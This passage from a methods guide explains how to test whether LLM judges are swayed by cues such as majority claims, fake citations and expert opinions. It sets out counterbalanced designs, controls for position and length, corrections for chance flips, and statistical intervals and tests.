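
Probabilities also allow a stricter check. From the probability of A before and after the cue, the tester can work out how reliable the judge must have taken the source to be:

r / (1 − r) = (odds on A before) / (odds on A after).

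A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 cuts the odds from 9 to 1.5, a factor of 6, so r = 6/7, or about 86%. A judge that weighs evidence consistently should give a similar r for the same source on every item. A judge whose r for an anonymous poll is 95% overrates polls. The check works only if the judge's probabilities match its accuracy, and many judges' probabilities do not. On the preference questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 7 to 25 points across the eight typed decision models.

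One reply to the Bayesian defence is that a judge asked for an independent verdict should not defer at all, even on close items. A developer might have an expert's opinion and want a second one. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and the judge, working alone, 70%. If both favour A, the odds that A is better are 4 × 2.33, which is a probability of about 90%. If the judge merely copied the expert, its own accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%, but its agreement would add no information, and the probability that A is better would stay at 80%.

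This reply is convincing when the judge is actually instructed to decide independently. CALM instructs the judge to disregard the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants, but it does not mention majorities or experts. If the deployed judge is supposed to assess only the responses, its prompt should include that instruction in both testing and deployment. Any change in verdict caused by the cue is then an error, even if Bayes' rule would permit it.

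### Taking away the cue's value as evidence

When a tester writes one cued prompt in favour of each response, the imaginary expert is right exactly half the time, so its opinion should not change the odds that either response is better. This is not evident from a single prompt, but the tester can add the sentence "A coin flip decided which assistant this note favours."

If the verdict still changes when the judge is given this notice, the change cannot be reasonable deference to the cue. A change that no longer occurs is harder to interpret, because the notice also works as a warning. The original change may have been reasonable, or it may have been bias that the warning suppressed. A deployed judge gets no such notice, so the tester should run the test both with and without it and not treat the lower figure as the judge's normal behaviour.

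Another design compares two false cues. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and kept only questions with at least two wrong options. A sentence before the question stated that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was X, one of the wrong options. The matched cue is the same sentence with the letter of another wrong option, X′. The two cues are therefore equally long and equally authoritative, and the correct answer is the same in both prompts. Without a cue, three small models chose X about 22% of the time. The cue naming X raised that share by 64 to 68 percentage points.

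These models answered questions rather than judging responses, but the same design can be used with a judge that chooses among three responses, one correct and two wrong (X and X′). The tester takes the share of verdicts for X when the cue names X and subtracts the share for X when the cue names X′. If the shares are 45% and 8%, naming X instead of X′ raised the share of verdicts for X by 37 percentage points. Both prompts include an expert's sentence, so any effect of its mere presence cancels out.

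The design needs a third response, which an ordinary pairwise test lacks. The expert's opinion also still counts as evidence under this design. The three models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Even without a cue, they chose the named wrong option about 22% of the time, so they were wrong at least that often. A domain expert might well have been more reliable.

Eftekharizadeh reports a further limit of the study, which asked the models to explain an answer already fixed as X. Changing the cue from X to X′ therefore changed both the option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer. These two effects are also hard to separate when a judge already leans toward X. The tester can avoid this problem by using only items on which the judge picks the correct response without a cue, because the expert then contradicts the judge in both versions.

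## Ruling out position, length and formatting effects

Adding a cue can change a verdict even when the claim in the cue has no effect on the judge. The judge may already favor the cued response because of its position, and the cue also adds words and can alter the layout. The tester therefore needs a design that separates these effects from the effect of the claim.

### How position bias gets into a cue test

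Position bias is a preference for a response because of its place in the prompt. The tester measures it by swapping the order of the two responses and counting how often the judge changes which response it prefers. A judge that always picks the first response will change its choice every time.

When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than it did when the same prompt was repeated, and GPT-4o changed 21 more. The five text-writing judges from 2026 changed only 1 to 6 more, while the eight typed decision models changed 8 to 24 more. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order, so that instruction isn't enough to prevent the effect. No standard correction would fit all the judges, because the two older ones favoured the first response and five of the typed decision models leaned toward the second.

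*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) found larger effects. The audit swapped the order of the two responses in 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark designed to be hard for judges. The smallest of the eight judges, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model each changed 11.7 to 14.7%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts (r = −0.96).

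These percentages include changes that a plain repeat would also have produced, which may explain part of the difference from the other 2026 judges. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% on a repeat, so only 6 points can be attributed to position. The LLMBar items may also be harder.

Position bias distorts the results of a cue test most when the cue always favours the second response and the tester has no verdicts on the uncued prompts, because a preference for the second position then looks like an effect of the cue. Comparing the verdict on each cued prompt with the verdict on the original, with the responses in the same order, removes most of this error, provided that no script reshuffles the responses between runs. The cue may still have a stronger effect when it favours the response in one position than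 in the other, and the tester can detect this only by testing both positions.

A fixed order also distorts accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues point out that CALM's released data always shows the better response first, so a judge that favours the first response looks accurate. When they shuffled the order so that the better response came first in half of the items, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better response on about 56% of the preference questions. The size of the swap's effect suggests that its accuracy was roughly 75% when the better response came first, as in CALM's data, and below 40% when it came second.

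### The counterbalanced design

Counterbalancing means running every combination of response order and cue target, which gives four prompts per item. Adding the uncued prompt in both orders brings the total to six. As before, R₁ is the better response and R₂ the worse one.

| Order | No cue | Cue favours R₁ | Cue favours R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ first | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
| R₂ first | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |

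The tester works through each item as follows:

1. Write the original prompt with R₁ first, then again with R₂ first.
2. Add the cue to each version, once in favour of R₁ and once in favour of R₂. A cue that names "Assistant B" needs a different letter when the order changes, or it will back the wrong response.
3. Send all six prompts as separate requests, and send the two originals a second time to measure chance.
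4. Translate each verdict from a letter into a response, because "B" means R₂ in one order and R₁ in the other.
5. Compare each cued verdict with the uncued verdict for the same order.

This makes eight requests per item, or 3,200 for 400 items. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid in October 2026, that would cost about $1 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $23 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A tester with a tighter budget can randomly assign one order to each item and use it for all that item's prompts. The averages remain fair, but the test no longer shows how order affects a particular item.

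In most prompts the first response is also labeled Assistant A, so swapping the responses cannot distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A. Counterbalancing cancels both preferences, so a tester needs extra prompts, with Assistant B printed first, only to find out which one the evaluator has.

### Separating the cue from the position

Suppose a judge produces the following results. Each row shows how often it picks the target response, without the cue and with it.

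| Target response | Place of target | Picked without cue | Picked with cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | First | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| R₁ | Second | 78% | 90% | +12 |
| R₂ | First | 22% | 30% | +8 |
| R₂ | Second | 38% | 58% | +20 |

A tester who always puts the cue on the second response, with R₁ and R₂ there equally often, sees the judge pick the cued response (90 + 58) / 2 = 74% of the time. A judge with no bias at all would pick the second response 50% of the time, so the cue seems to be worth 24 points. The full table gives a different answer:

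- **Position effect.** Without a cue, the judge picks the second response (78 + 38) / 2 = 58% of the time, which is 8 points above 50%.
- **Cue effect.** The average of the four changes is (8 + 12 + 8 + 20) / 4 = 12 points.
- **Interaction.** The cue adds (12 + 20) / 2 = 16 points in second place and (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 points in first place, a difference of 8. In second place, it therefore adds 4 points more than its average of 12.

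Only 12 points of the 24-point apparent effect are the cue's average effect. Position accounts for another 8, and the cue's extra effect in second place accounts for the remaining 4.

The four cued cells are enough to find the cue effect. On average, the judge picks the target (70 + 90 + 30 + 58) / 4 = 62% of the time, again 12 points above 50%. But the judge picks the target more often when it appears second (74%) than first (50%), and the cued cells alone can't explain why. The judge may favor the second position, or the cue may have more effect there. The uncued prompts are needed to tell these explanations apart.

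A test in CALM's order, with R₁ first and the cue favouring R₂, would produce only the last row. Its result would be 20 points, even though it compares each cued prompt with an original in the same order.

An interaction measured in percentage points can also come from a ceiling effect, since a share of 78% can rise by at most 22 points. The tester can check this by converting each share p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. In this example, the cue raises the log-odds by about 0.87 in second place and 0.39 in first place, so the difference is not just a ceiling effect.

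### Why items that depend on the order should stay in

Some testers deal with position bias by keeping only the items on which the judge picks the same response in both orders. This removes many of the close comparisons, which are also the ones that most cues change most easily, as the typed decision models showed.

Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 75 of 100 items. A cue changes 3 verdicts among those 75 and 8 among the 25 inconsistent items, so the flip rate over all items is 11%. Discarding the inconsistent items lowers the rate to 3 / 75 = 4%, which makes the judge look robust because the hard items have been removed.

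Discarding items where the verdict changes with the order also makes comparisons between judges unfair. The typed decision model Tev1 gave the same verdict in both orders on 75% of the preference questions, and Perplexity Decider on 92%. The tester would drop 25% of the items for Tev1 and only 8% for Perplexity Decider, so the judge with the stronger position bias would get the easier test.

It is better to keep every item and report the order-consistent ones separately, if at all. If the judge returns probabilities, the tester can also average each response's probability over the two orders, which removes position bias by construction because each response appears once in each position. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by −0.2 to +3.8 points, while doubling the number of judge calls.

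The test should handle disagreement between the two orders the way the deployed system does. If that system averages the verdicts from both orders, the tester should compare the averages with and without the cue. If it records a tie when the verdicts disagree, the tester should treat a tie as a third possible verdict and count a switch from R₁ to a tie as a change.

### Length and the controls for added text

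Every cue adds text, and judges react to length. Lukassen and colleagues padded responses by repeating their content in more words. When they padded the better response, the 2026 text-writing judges picked it 10 to 19 points less often, and the median judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, picked padded responses 9 to 13 points more often. Yang and colleagues used a fixed, harmless padding string and measured a verbosity bias rate of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases.

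Invented quotations may have changed more verdicts than web addresses partly because they are longer. In the item about the bird that leaves its nest, the response has 13 words. The book reference adds 17 words, the invented Mandela quotation adds more than 50, and the web address adds a single string. The judges may have reacted to the sources, to the extra words or to both. To find out, the tester would need to add a bracketed remark of the same length that cites nothing.

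The simplest control for length is a placebo cue that is as long as the real cue but favors neither answer. For the majority claim "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question", a placebo could read "90% of people believe that questions like this one are about numbers". Both have twelve words and mention 90% of people. However, the placebo does not name Assistant B, and a judge might respond to the name alone.

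A neutral note helps testers avoid mistaking the effect of adding any note for prejudice. Alongside notes about an assistant's identity, such as being female or a refugee, Lukassen and colleagues tested one that identified the assistant as a software engineer. It changed 2 to 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the typed decision models and no more than 2 for the 2026 text-writing judges. The identity notes generally changed no more verdicts than the neutral one, so most of their small effect came from adding any note. One model, Kev, was a partial exception, with 9 changes for the identity notes and 5 for the neutral one.

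A neutral note may still carry information. "Software engineer" could suggest competence on the programming questions in the preference data. Adding two seemingly irrelevant sentences about an assistant's love of pasta and foreign desserts changed 7 verdicts in 100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 2 for the software engineer note. A tester should therefore try two or three neutral texts rather than rely on one.

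The tester should also compare the cue and the placebo by their net shift toward the target response, with both texts applied to the same response, rather than subtract the number of verdicts changed under the placebo from the number changed under the cue. Subtracting these counts can hide a cue's effect because they ignore the direction of the changes. Tev1 changed 4 verdicts in 100 beyond chance under the majority claims, which were the cue, and 5 under the software engineer note, which was the placebo. Yet the claims raised the probability of the response they favoured by 0.04 on average, while the note lowered the probability of the assistant it named by 0.04.

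Two further controls add text to both responses rather than only one. In the first, both responses carry the same sentence with a different number, for example "10% of readers preferred this answer" and "90% of readers preferred this answer", and the tester then swaps the numbers. In the second, each response carries a different label, such as "written by an expert" and "written by a student", and the tester swaps the labels. In both controls, the total amount of text stays the same and only the assignment of the claims changes.

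| Control | What it holds constant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length-matched placebo | Number of added words and their place | Whether naming one response affects the verdict |
| Neutral note | Naming one response | Length, unless matched, and any hint in the note |
| Same sentence on both responses, different claim | Added text and naming | Whether the judge rewards the high number or penalises the low one |
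| Two labels swapped | Added text and naming | Which label causes the effect, and what labels do in general |

Swapping two labels also changes a response's share more than adding one label does. If "expert" raises a response's share by 6 points and "student" lowers it by 4, swapping them moves the share by 20 points, because each response loses one label and gains the other. That figure isn't comparable with the 6-point effect of adding one expert label to an unlabelled prompt.

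### Layout, ties and unreadable verdicts

Identical text can produce a different verdict in a different layout. Lukassen and colleagues moved the question and the two responses from one block of text into separate fields. The typed decision models changed between 0.8% (Jev) and 10.4% (Solar Decide) of their verdicts on the original prompts. Solar Decide's figure is mostly chance, since it changed about one verdict in ten even when the layout stayed the same. Clef Flash repeated every verdict when the layout stayed the same, but changed 9.4% of them in the new layout.

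The original and cued prompts should therefore share the same headings, line breaks and fields. When the cue has its own field, adding that field to the original prompt with a placebo in it keeps the structure the same.

Software that processes the verdicts can also introduce position bias. When the two probabilities are equal, three of the typed decision models always return the first option. Tev1 did this in 414 of 15,195 requests. Counting these answers as choices would make an undecided judge appear to prefer the first option, so Lukassen and colleagues recorded them as no verdict.

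In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated each pair. The program recorded A whenever it could not read a judge's first-round verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. In a cue test, a cue that led the judge to write longer explanations could cause more replies to be cut off before the verdict. This rule would then produce an apparent shift toward A that the judge never made. The tester should save the raw replies, record unreadable ones as missing, and check whether they are more common with the cue than without it.

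### Cues in a later turn

For a cue in a later turn, the basic control is a message that asks for the verdict again without making a claim. If the message with the cue also restates the earlier verdict, the control needs to restate it too. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models about moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then showed each dilemma again with a reminder of the model's earlier answer and an argument for another position. In "memory-only" trials, they included the reminder without an argument to separate the effects of the two. The models made moral judgments rather than comparing responses, but the same control works for a judge.

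The reminder matters because it can influence the answer by itself. Wang and Koch found that views presented as a model's own earlier judgment had more influence on it than the same views from other sources. A judge might therefore hold on to a verdict more firmly when the message repeats it. In the following invented results, the judge had picked Assistant A:

| Later message | Verdicts changed |
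|---|---|
| Please give your verdict again. | 12% |
| Your verdict was A. Please give your verdict again. | 7% |
| Your verdict was A. Most people prefer B. Please give your verdict again. | 19% |

Here the claim accounts for 19 − 7 = 12 points. Comparing the last message with the first would give only 7 points, because the reminder prevents some verdicts from changing and so hides part of the claim's effect.

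The last message also contradicts the judge, so the judge may be yielding to the contradiction rather than to the majority. A version that says "I prefer B" contradicts the judge without mentioning a majority. The tester should also include messages in which the majority agrees with the judge. If verdicts change about as often with those messages, the direction of the majority's claim has little effect. Wang and Koch included a similar control, with arguments for positions on the same side of the scale as the model's first answer.

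## Flip rates, robustness rates and the correction for chance

For each cued prompt, the tester now has three verdicts: y from the first sending of the original prompt, y′ from the repeat, and ŷ from the cued prompt. Over N cued prompts, the two basic rates are

RR = (number of prompts with ŷ = y) / N

CR = (number of prompts with y′ = y) / N.

The flip rate is 1 − RR. Some of those flips would have happened without the cue, and 1 − CR estimates how many. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other and call the result the excess:

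E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

Suppose a tester adds a majority claim to 150 items and gets these invented results:

| | Cued verdict same as first | Cued verdict different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat same as first | 111 | 24 | 135 |
| Repeat different | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 120 | 30 | 150 |

The robustness rate is 120/150 = 80%, so the flip rate is 20%. The consistency rate is 135/150 = 90%, so the excess flip rate is 10%, half the flip rate.

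Both rates should cover the same prompts. When one of the three verdicts is missing, Lukassen and colleagues drop that prompt from both rates. If the verdict should change, as in CALM's fallacy test, an unchanged verdict is the error, and the excess becomes RR − (1 − CR).

When a judge gives scores, the tester has to decide how large a change counts as a flip. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of how easily judges change their verdicts, counts only changes of two or more points on a five-point scale, which excludes small drift in the scores.

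### Why judges change their verdicts on identical prompts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. CALM ran its judges at a temperature of 0.7, so their verdicts could vary by chance. CALM also had its judges write an explanation before the verdict. The 2026 judges wrote 90 to 540 tokens in response, and a different word early on can lead to a different verdict.

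Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. At that setting the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, its answer should never change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1-mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and its flip rate on one of them was 50%.

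The likely cause is the hardware. A server processes many requests together, and how it groups them can change the order in which it adds numbers. The rounding errors then differ slightly, which is enough to change the choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely.

The size of the remaining variation depends on the judge and the items. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports on four judges from the Gemini and Claude families, all with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. Claude Haiku changed 0.13% of its verdicts on a repeat, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10%. On close calls, the figure rose to about 40%.

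A stable average can hide changes in individual verdicts between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the run at temperature zero. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Testers therefore have to compare individual verdicts to measure consistency.

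Temperature zero isn't always available. Three of the five text-writing judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested did not accept a temperature setting. Where it is available, it can exaggerate or hide the effect of a cue. For example, a judge that answers with a single token might pick Assistant A in 55% of runs without a cue and 45% with it. At temperature zero, it would pick A every time without the cue and B every time with it, so a 10-point shift would become a certain flip. If the cue instead lowered A's share from 95% to 60%, the judge would pick A with or without the cue at temperature zero, and the 35-point shift would disappear.

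Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. He gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 100%. This removes the random variation within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The tester should use the deployed judge's temperature and measure the resulting noise.

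### CALM's results after the correction

Ye and colleagues published both rates for each judge but not the difference between them. The table below shows that difference for the majority claim and the fake citation.

| Judge | CR | RR, majority | Excess, majority | RR, citation | Excess, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.906 | 0.688 | 0.218 | 0.662 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.856 | 0.638 | 0.218 | 0.846 | 0.010 |
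| GPT-4o | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.134 | 0.787 | 0.138 |
| GLM-4 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.194 | 0.796 | 0.088 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.915 | 0.610 | 0.305 | 0.865 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2 | 0.904 | 0.710 | 0.194 | 0.779 | 0.125 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts when a response carried a fake citation and 14% when the prompt stayed the same, so the citation accounts for only one percentage point. Claude 3.5 changed 39% of its verdicts under the majority claim and 8.5% on a repeat, a difference of 30.5 points.

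The correction also changes how the judges compare. On the majority claim, ChatGPT's robustness rate is 5 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo's, but the two have the same excess. On citations, Claude 3.5 has the highest robustness rate, but GPT-4-Turbo has the lowest excess.

These subtractions are approximate because the consistency rates come from all 439 preference items, while the robustness rates in these two tests come from 150 of them. If those 150 were closer calls than the rest, the judges would have changed more verdicts on them by chance, and the excess would be too high. Lukassen and colleagues note that the released data does not identify the 150 items, so nobody can use it to check this.

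Small samples add further uncertainty. Treating the two rates as independent, the standard error of GPT-4-Turbo's excess is

√[(0.846 × 0.154) / 150 + (0.856 × 0.144) / 439] ≈ 0.034.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −6 to 8 points, which is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one. For Claude 3.5, it runs from about 22 to 39 points, well above zero. Newer models have since replaced these judges, and by October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues could still access only two of the six, so the table is useful for learning the method but not for choosing a judge.

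### Why the excess understates the effect

Subtracting the chance flips usually leaves fewer flips than the cue caused, because a pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts. If the cue reverses a verdict and chance reverses it again, the judge gives its original verdict and no flip is counted.

Let b be the probability that the cue reverses a verdict and c the probability that chance does, and assume the two act independently. The last column shows the results for 100 prompts when b = 0.20 and c = 0.10.

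| Cue reverses | Chance reverses | Probability | Observed verdict | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | (1 − b)(1 − c) | Same | 72 |
| Yes | No | b(1 − c) | Changed | 18 |
| No | Yes | (1 − b)c | Changed | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | bc | Same | 2 |

The flip rate is the sum of the two middle rows:

b(1 − c) + (1 − b)c = b + c − 2bc = 0.26.

On a plain repeat, only chance acts, so the judge changes c = 0.10 of its verdicts. The excess is

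E = (b + c − 2bc) − c = b(1 − 2c) = 0.16.

The cue reversed 20 verdicts in 100, but the excess is only 16. Chance undid 2 of those reversals and caused only 8 visible flips on the cued prompts, but the correction subtracts 10.

A tester could recover b by dividing the excess by 1 − 2c, which gives 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20. Lukassen and colleagues decided against this. Dividing by a number below one enlarges the random error, especially for the least consistent judges. The formula also assumes that chance and cues act independently, which is doubtful because both tend to change close calls.

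Whether or not chance and cue reversals are independent, the excess is b − 2s, where s is the share of prompts on which both occur. In the example, s is 0.02, but it could be as high as 0.10 if every chance reversal fell on a prompt that the cue also reversed. The excess would then be zero, even though the cue had reversed a fifth of the verdicts.

Looking at a single item shows why close calls cause this problem. Suppose the judge picks R₁ with probability p on the original prompt and p′ on the cued one, and that its runs are independent. The expected excess on that item is

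[p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′] − 2p(1 − p) = (p − p′)(2p − 1).

| p without cue | p′ with cue | Real shift | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 20 points | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 20 points | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 20 points | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 20 points | −0.08 |

When the judge picks each response half the time, the excess is zero whatever the cue does, because a 50/50 first verdict agrees with any later verdict half the time. In the last row, the cue strengthens an existing preference and makes the judge more consistent, so the excess is negative. The factor 2p − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the excess never exceeds the real shift. A clearly positive excess is therefore good evidence of an effect, but a small excess from an inconsistent judge is weak evidence that there is none. The net shift toward the cue takes direction into account, so it can reveal an effect even when the judge is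 inconsistent.

For consistent judges, such as most of the typed decision models, the excess is almost exactly b. At a consistency rate of 0.91, typical of the least consistent judges from 2026, the excess underestimates b by about 18%.

### Several runs per prompt

Instead of only subtracting chance flips, the tester can reduce them by running each prompt three times and taking the majority verdict. Suppose each run departs from the judge's usual verdict with probability e. Two single runs then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 10% when e is about 5.3%. The majority of three runs is unusual only when at least two of them are:

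3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.008.

Two such majorities disagree only 1.6% of the time. With a cue that reverses 20% of the judge's usual verdicts, the two methods compare as follows:

| | One run per prompt | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Changed on repetition | 10% | 1.6% |
| Flip rate | 26% | 21.0% |
| Excess flip rate | 16% | 19.4% |
| Requests per item | 3 | 9 |

The majority vote brings the excess close to the true 20%. If the tester skips the repeat and compares the cued majority with the original majority, six requests are enough, and the uncorrected flip rate is off by only one point.

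This calculation assumes that the judge is equally inconsistent on every item, but real judges are consistent on most items and inconsistent on a few. Suppose the judge gives the same answer every time on 80 of 100 items and picks at random between two answers on the other 20. Two runs disagree on half of those 20, which again gives a chance flip rate of 10%. Taking the majority vote of three runs does not reduce this rate, because the majority of three random picks is also random.

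A better use of repeated runs is to measure how often the judge favours the target response on each prompt, with and without the cue. This picks up a shift from 50% to 70%, for example, which comparing single verdicts would mostly miss. The rates also describe the deployed judge if it runs once per item. A majority vote describes a steadier judge, so it is the right choice only if the deployed system also votes.

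Extra runs soon bring less benefit than extra items. In Miller's example of questions with evenly spread difficulty, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* similarly reports that neighbouring positions in model rankings were hard to tell apart more because of the limited number of prompts than because of the judge's inconsistency.

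### An interval around the excess

The 10-point excess in the table of 150 items is an estimate, and another 150 items would give a different one. Lukassen and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing new samples:

1. Draw 150 items at random from the 150 in the test, putting each one back after it is drawn. Some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
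2. Include all the prompts and verdicts that belong to each drawn item.
3. Compute the excess.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
5. Cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Drawing whole items matters when each item has several cued prompts. Lukassen and colleagues attached twelve identity notes to each of 439 items, which made 5,268 prompts. These prompts are not independent, because if an item is a close call, many of its twelve notes may change the verdict. In the extreme case where all twelve notes on an item always had the same effect, the test would contain only 439 independent observations, and an interval based on 5,268 would be too narrow by a factor of √12, or about 3.5.

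Miller found that taking the grouping into account nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a school mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, and tripled it on DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which also resamples whole questions, cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

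A formula is enough for a simple design, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary there. With one cued prompt per item, the excess is the share of items on which only the cued verdict changed minus the share on which only the repeat did, here 24/150 − 9/150 = 0.10. Its standard error is

√[(0.16 + 0.06 − 0.10²) / 150] ≈ 0.037.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 3 to 17 points. With several cued prompts per item, the tester can calculate the standard error by computing the excess for each item and dividing the standard deviation of these values by the square root of the number of items. This works when every item has the same number of prompts.

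### Could chance alone have produced the excess?

If the cue has no effect, the cued prompt is just another repeat, and exchanging its verdict with that of the real repeat should make no difference. The *permutation test* that Lukassen and colleagues use is based on this idea. Within each item, a program randomly picks which verdict to treat as the repeat and treats the others as cued. It computes the excess, shuffles again, and does this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the excess is at least as far from zero as the real one. (The program adds one to both counts, so that the p-value can never be exactly zero.)

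In the example, the repeat and cued verdicts agree on 117 of the 150 items, so those items can't affect the result. On each of the other 33, exactly one of the two differs from the first verdict, and if the cue has no effect, it is equally likely to be either one. The cued verdict was the one that differed on 24 of them. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 9 would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

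The more judges and cues a study tests, the more likely it is to find an effect by chance. Lukassen and colleagues ran this test on 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a cue. If no cue worked, four or five combinations would still be expected to show an effect at the usual threshold of 0.05. They corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects at 5%.

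The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with a threshold of 0.05 × i/m. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. For four tests with p-values of 0.003, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.200, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Holm's method, a stricter alternative, limits the chance of even one false alarm and would count only the first two as significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers both. It applies them to every comparison in the analysis, because correcting only the comparisons reported in a paper would not properly control false alarms.

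### The smallest effect worth calling a bias

A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. For a judge that never changes a verdict by chance, even a few flips are significant. Of the 88 combinations, 81 showed a significant excess after the correction, including effects of only 2 points.

Lukassen and colleagues therefore set a smallest effect of interest, δ = 0.05 (5 points), and compared it with the 95% interval of the excess. If the whole interval lies above 5 points, they call the result a bias. If the whole interval lies below 5 points, there is no bias of that size. If the interval includes 5 points, the result is unclear. Only 43 of the 88 combinations counted as biases. The 10-point excess in the example is unclear, despite its p-value of 0.014, because its interval starts at 3 points.

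The "unclear" label prevents a noisy judge from passing as an unbiased one. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight typed decision models, but its frequent chance flips widened its intervals and left seven of its twelve tests unclear.

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 5 points is a judgment, and they also report results for 2 and 10 points. A developer who turns millions of verdicts into training labels may care about a 2-point bias that wouldn't matter in an informal comparison of two chatbots. The tester should choose the margin before seeing the results, to avoid picking one that gives the desired answer. The intervals in this rule are not corrected for the number of tests, so a result that only just meets the rule deserves some caution in a large study.

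### How many items a test needs

The 95% interval for a flip rate of 20% on 150 items extends

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 150) ≈ 0.064

either side, so the flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 26%. To narrow this to 3 points either side, the test needs

n = 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.03² ≈ 683 items.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many items. The excess needs more items than the flip rate, because the repeat adds its own noise. With the proportions in the example, an interval of 3 points either side takes

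n = 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.03² ≈ 900 items,

where 0.21 is the variance from the standard error above.

Adding more versions of the cue to the same items is a poor substitute for adding more items. Lukassen and colleagues added three kinds of citation to each of 150 items, but the intervals for the text-writing judges from 2026 were still 12 to 17 points wide, about the same as in the example with one cued prompt per item.

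The tester can also work backward from the conclusion that the test should be able to support. Suppose the true excess is 10 points and the tester wants an 80% chance that the interval will lie entirely above the 5-point margin. Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to this case, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21 / 0.05² ≈ 660 items.

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and 0.05 is the distance between the true excess and the margin. With 150 items, the test result would usually be "unclear". A pilot with 50 or 100 items can give a rough estimate of the variance, which depends on how often the judge changes its verdict with and without the cue.

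### Modelling the verdicts directly

Flip rates ignore much of what the tester knows about each prompt, such as the order and length of the responses. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression model that estimates several influences on a judge at once. For a counterbalanced cue test, such a model could be

log-odds of picking R₁ = β₀ + β₁ × cue + β₂ × position + β₃ × length + uᵢ.

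The cue variable is 1 when the cue favours R₁, −1 when it favours R₂ and 0 when there is no cue. Position is 1 when R₁ comes first and −1 when it comes second, and length is the difference in length between the responses. The term uᵢ is how strongly the judge prefers R₁ on item i for other reasons. The tester is mainly interested in β₁, the effect of the cue when the other influences are held constant.

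The model uses the verdict itself, so it shows the direction of the cue's effect and doesn't need a separate correction for chance. It treats random variation as part of every verdict and tests whether the cue shifts the odds. It can also include several judges and estimate the size of the cue's effect on each.

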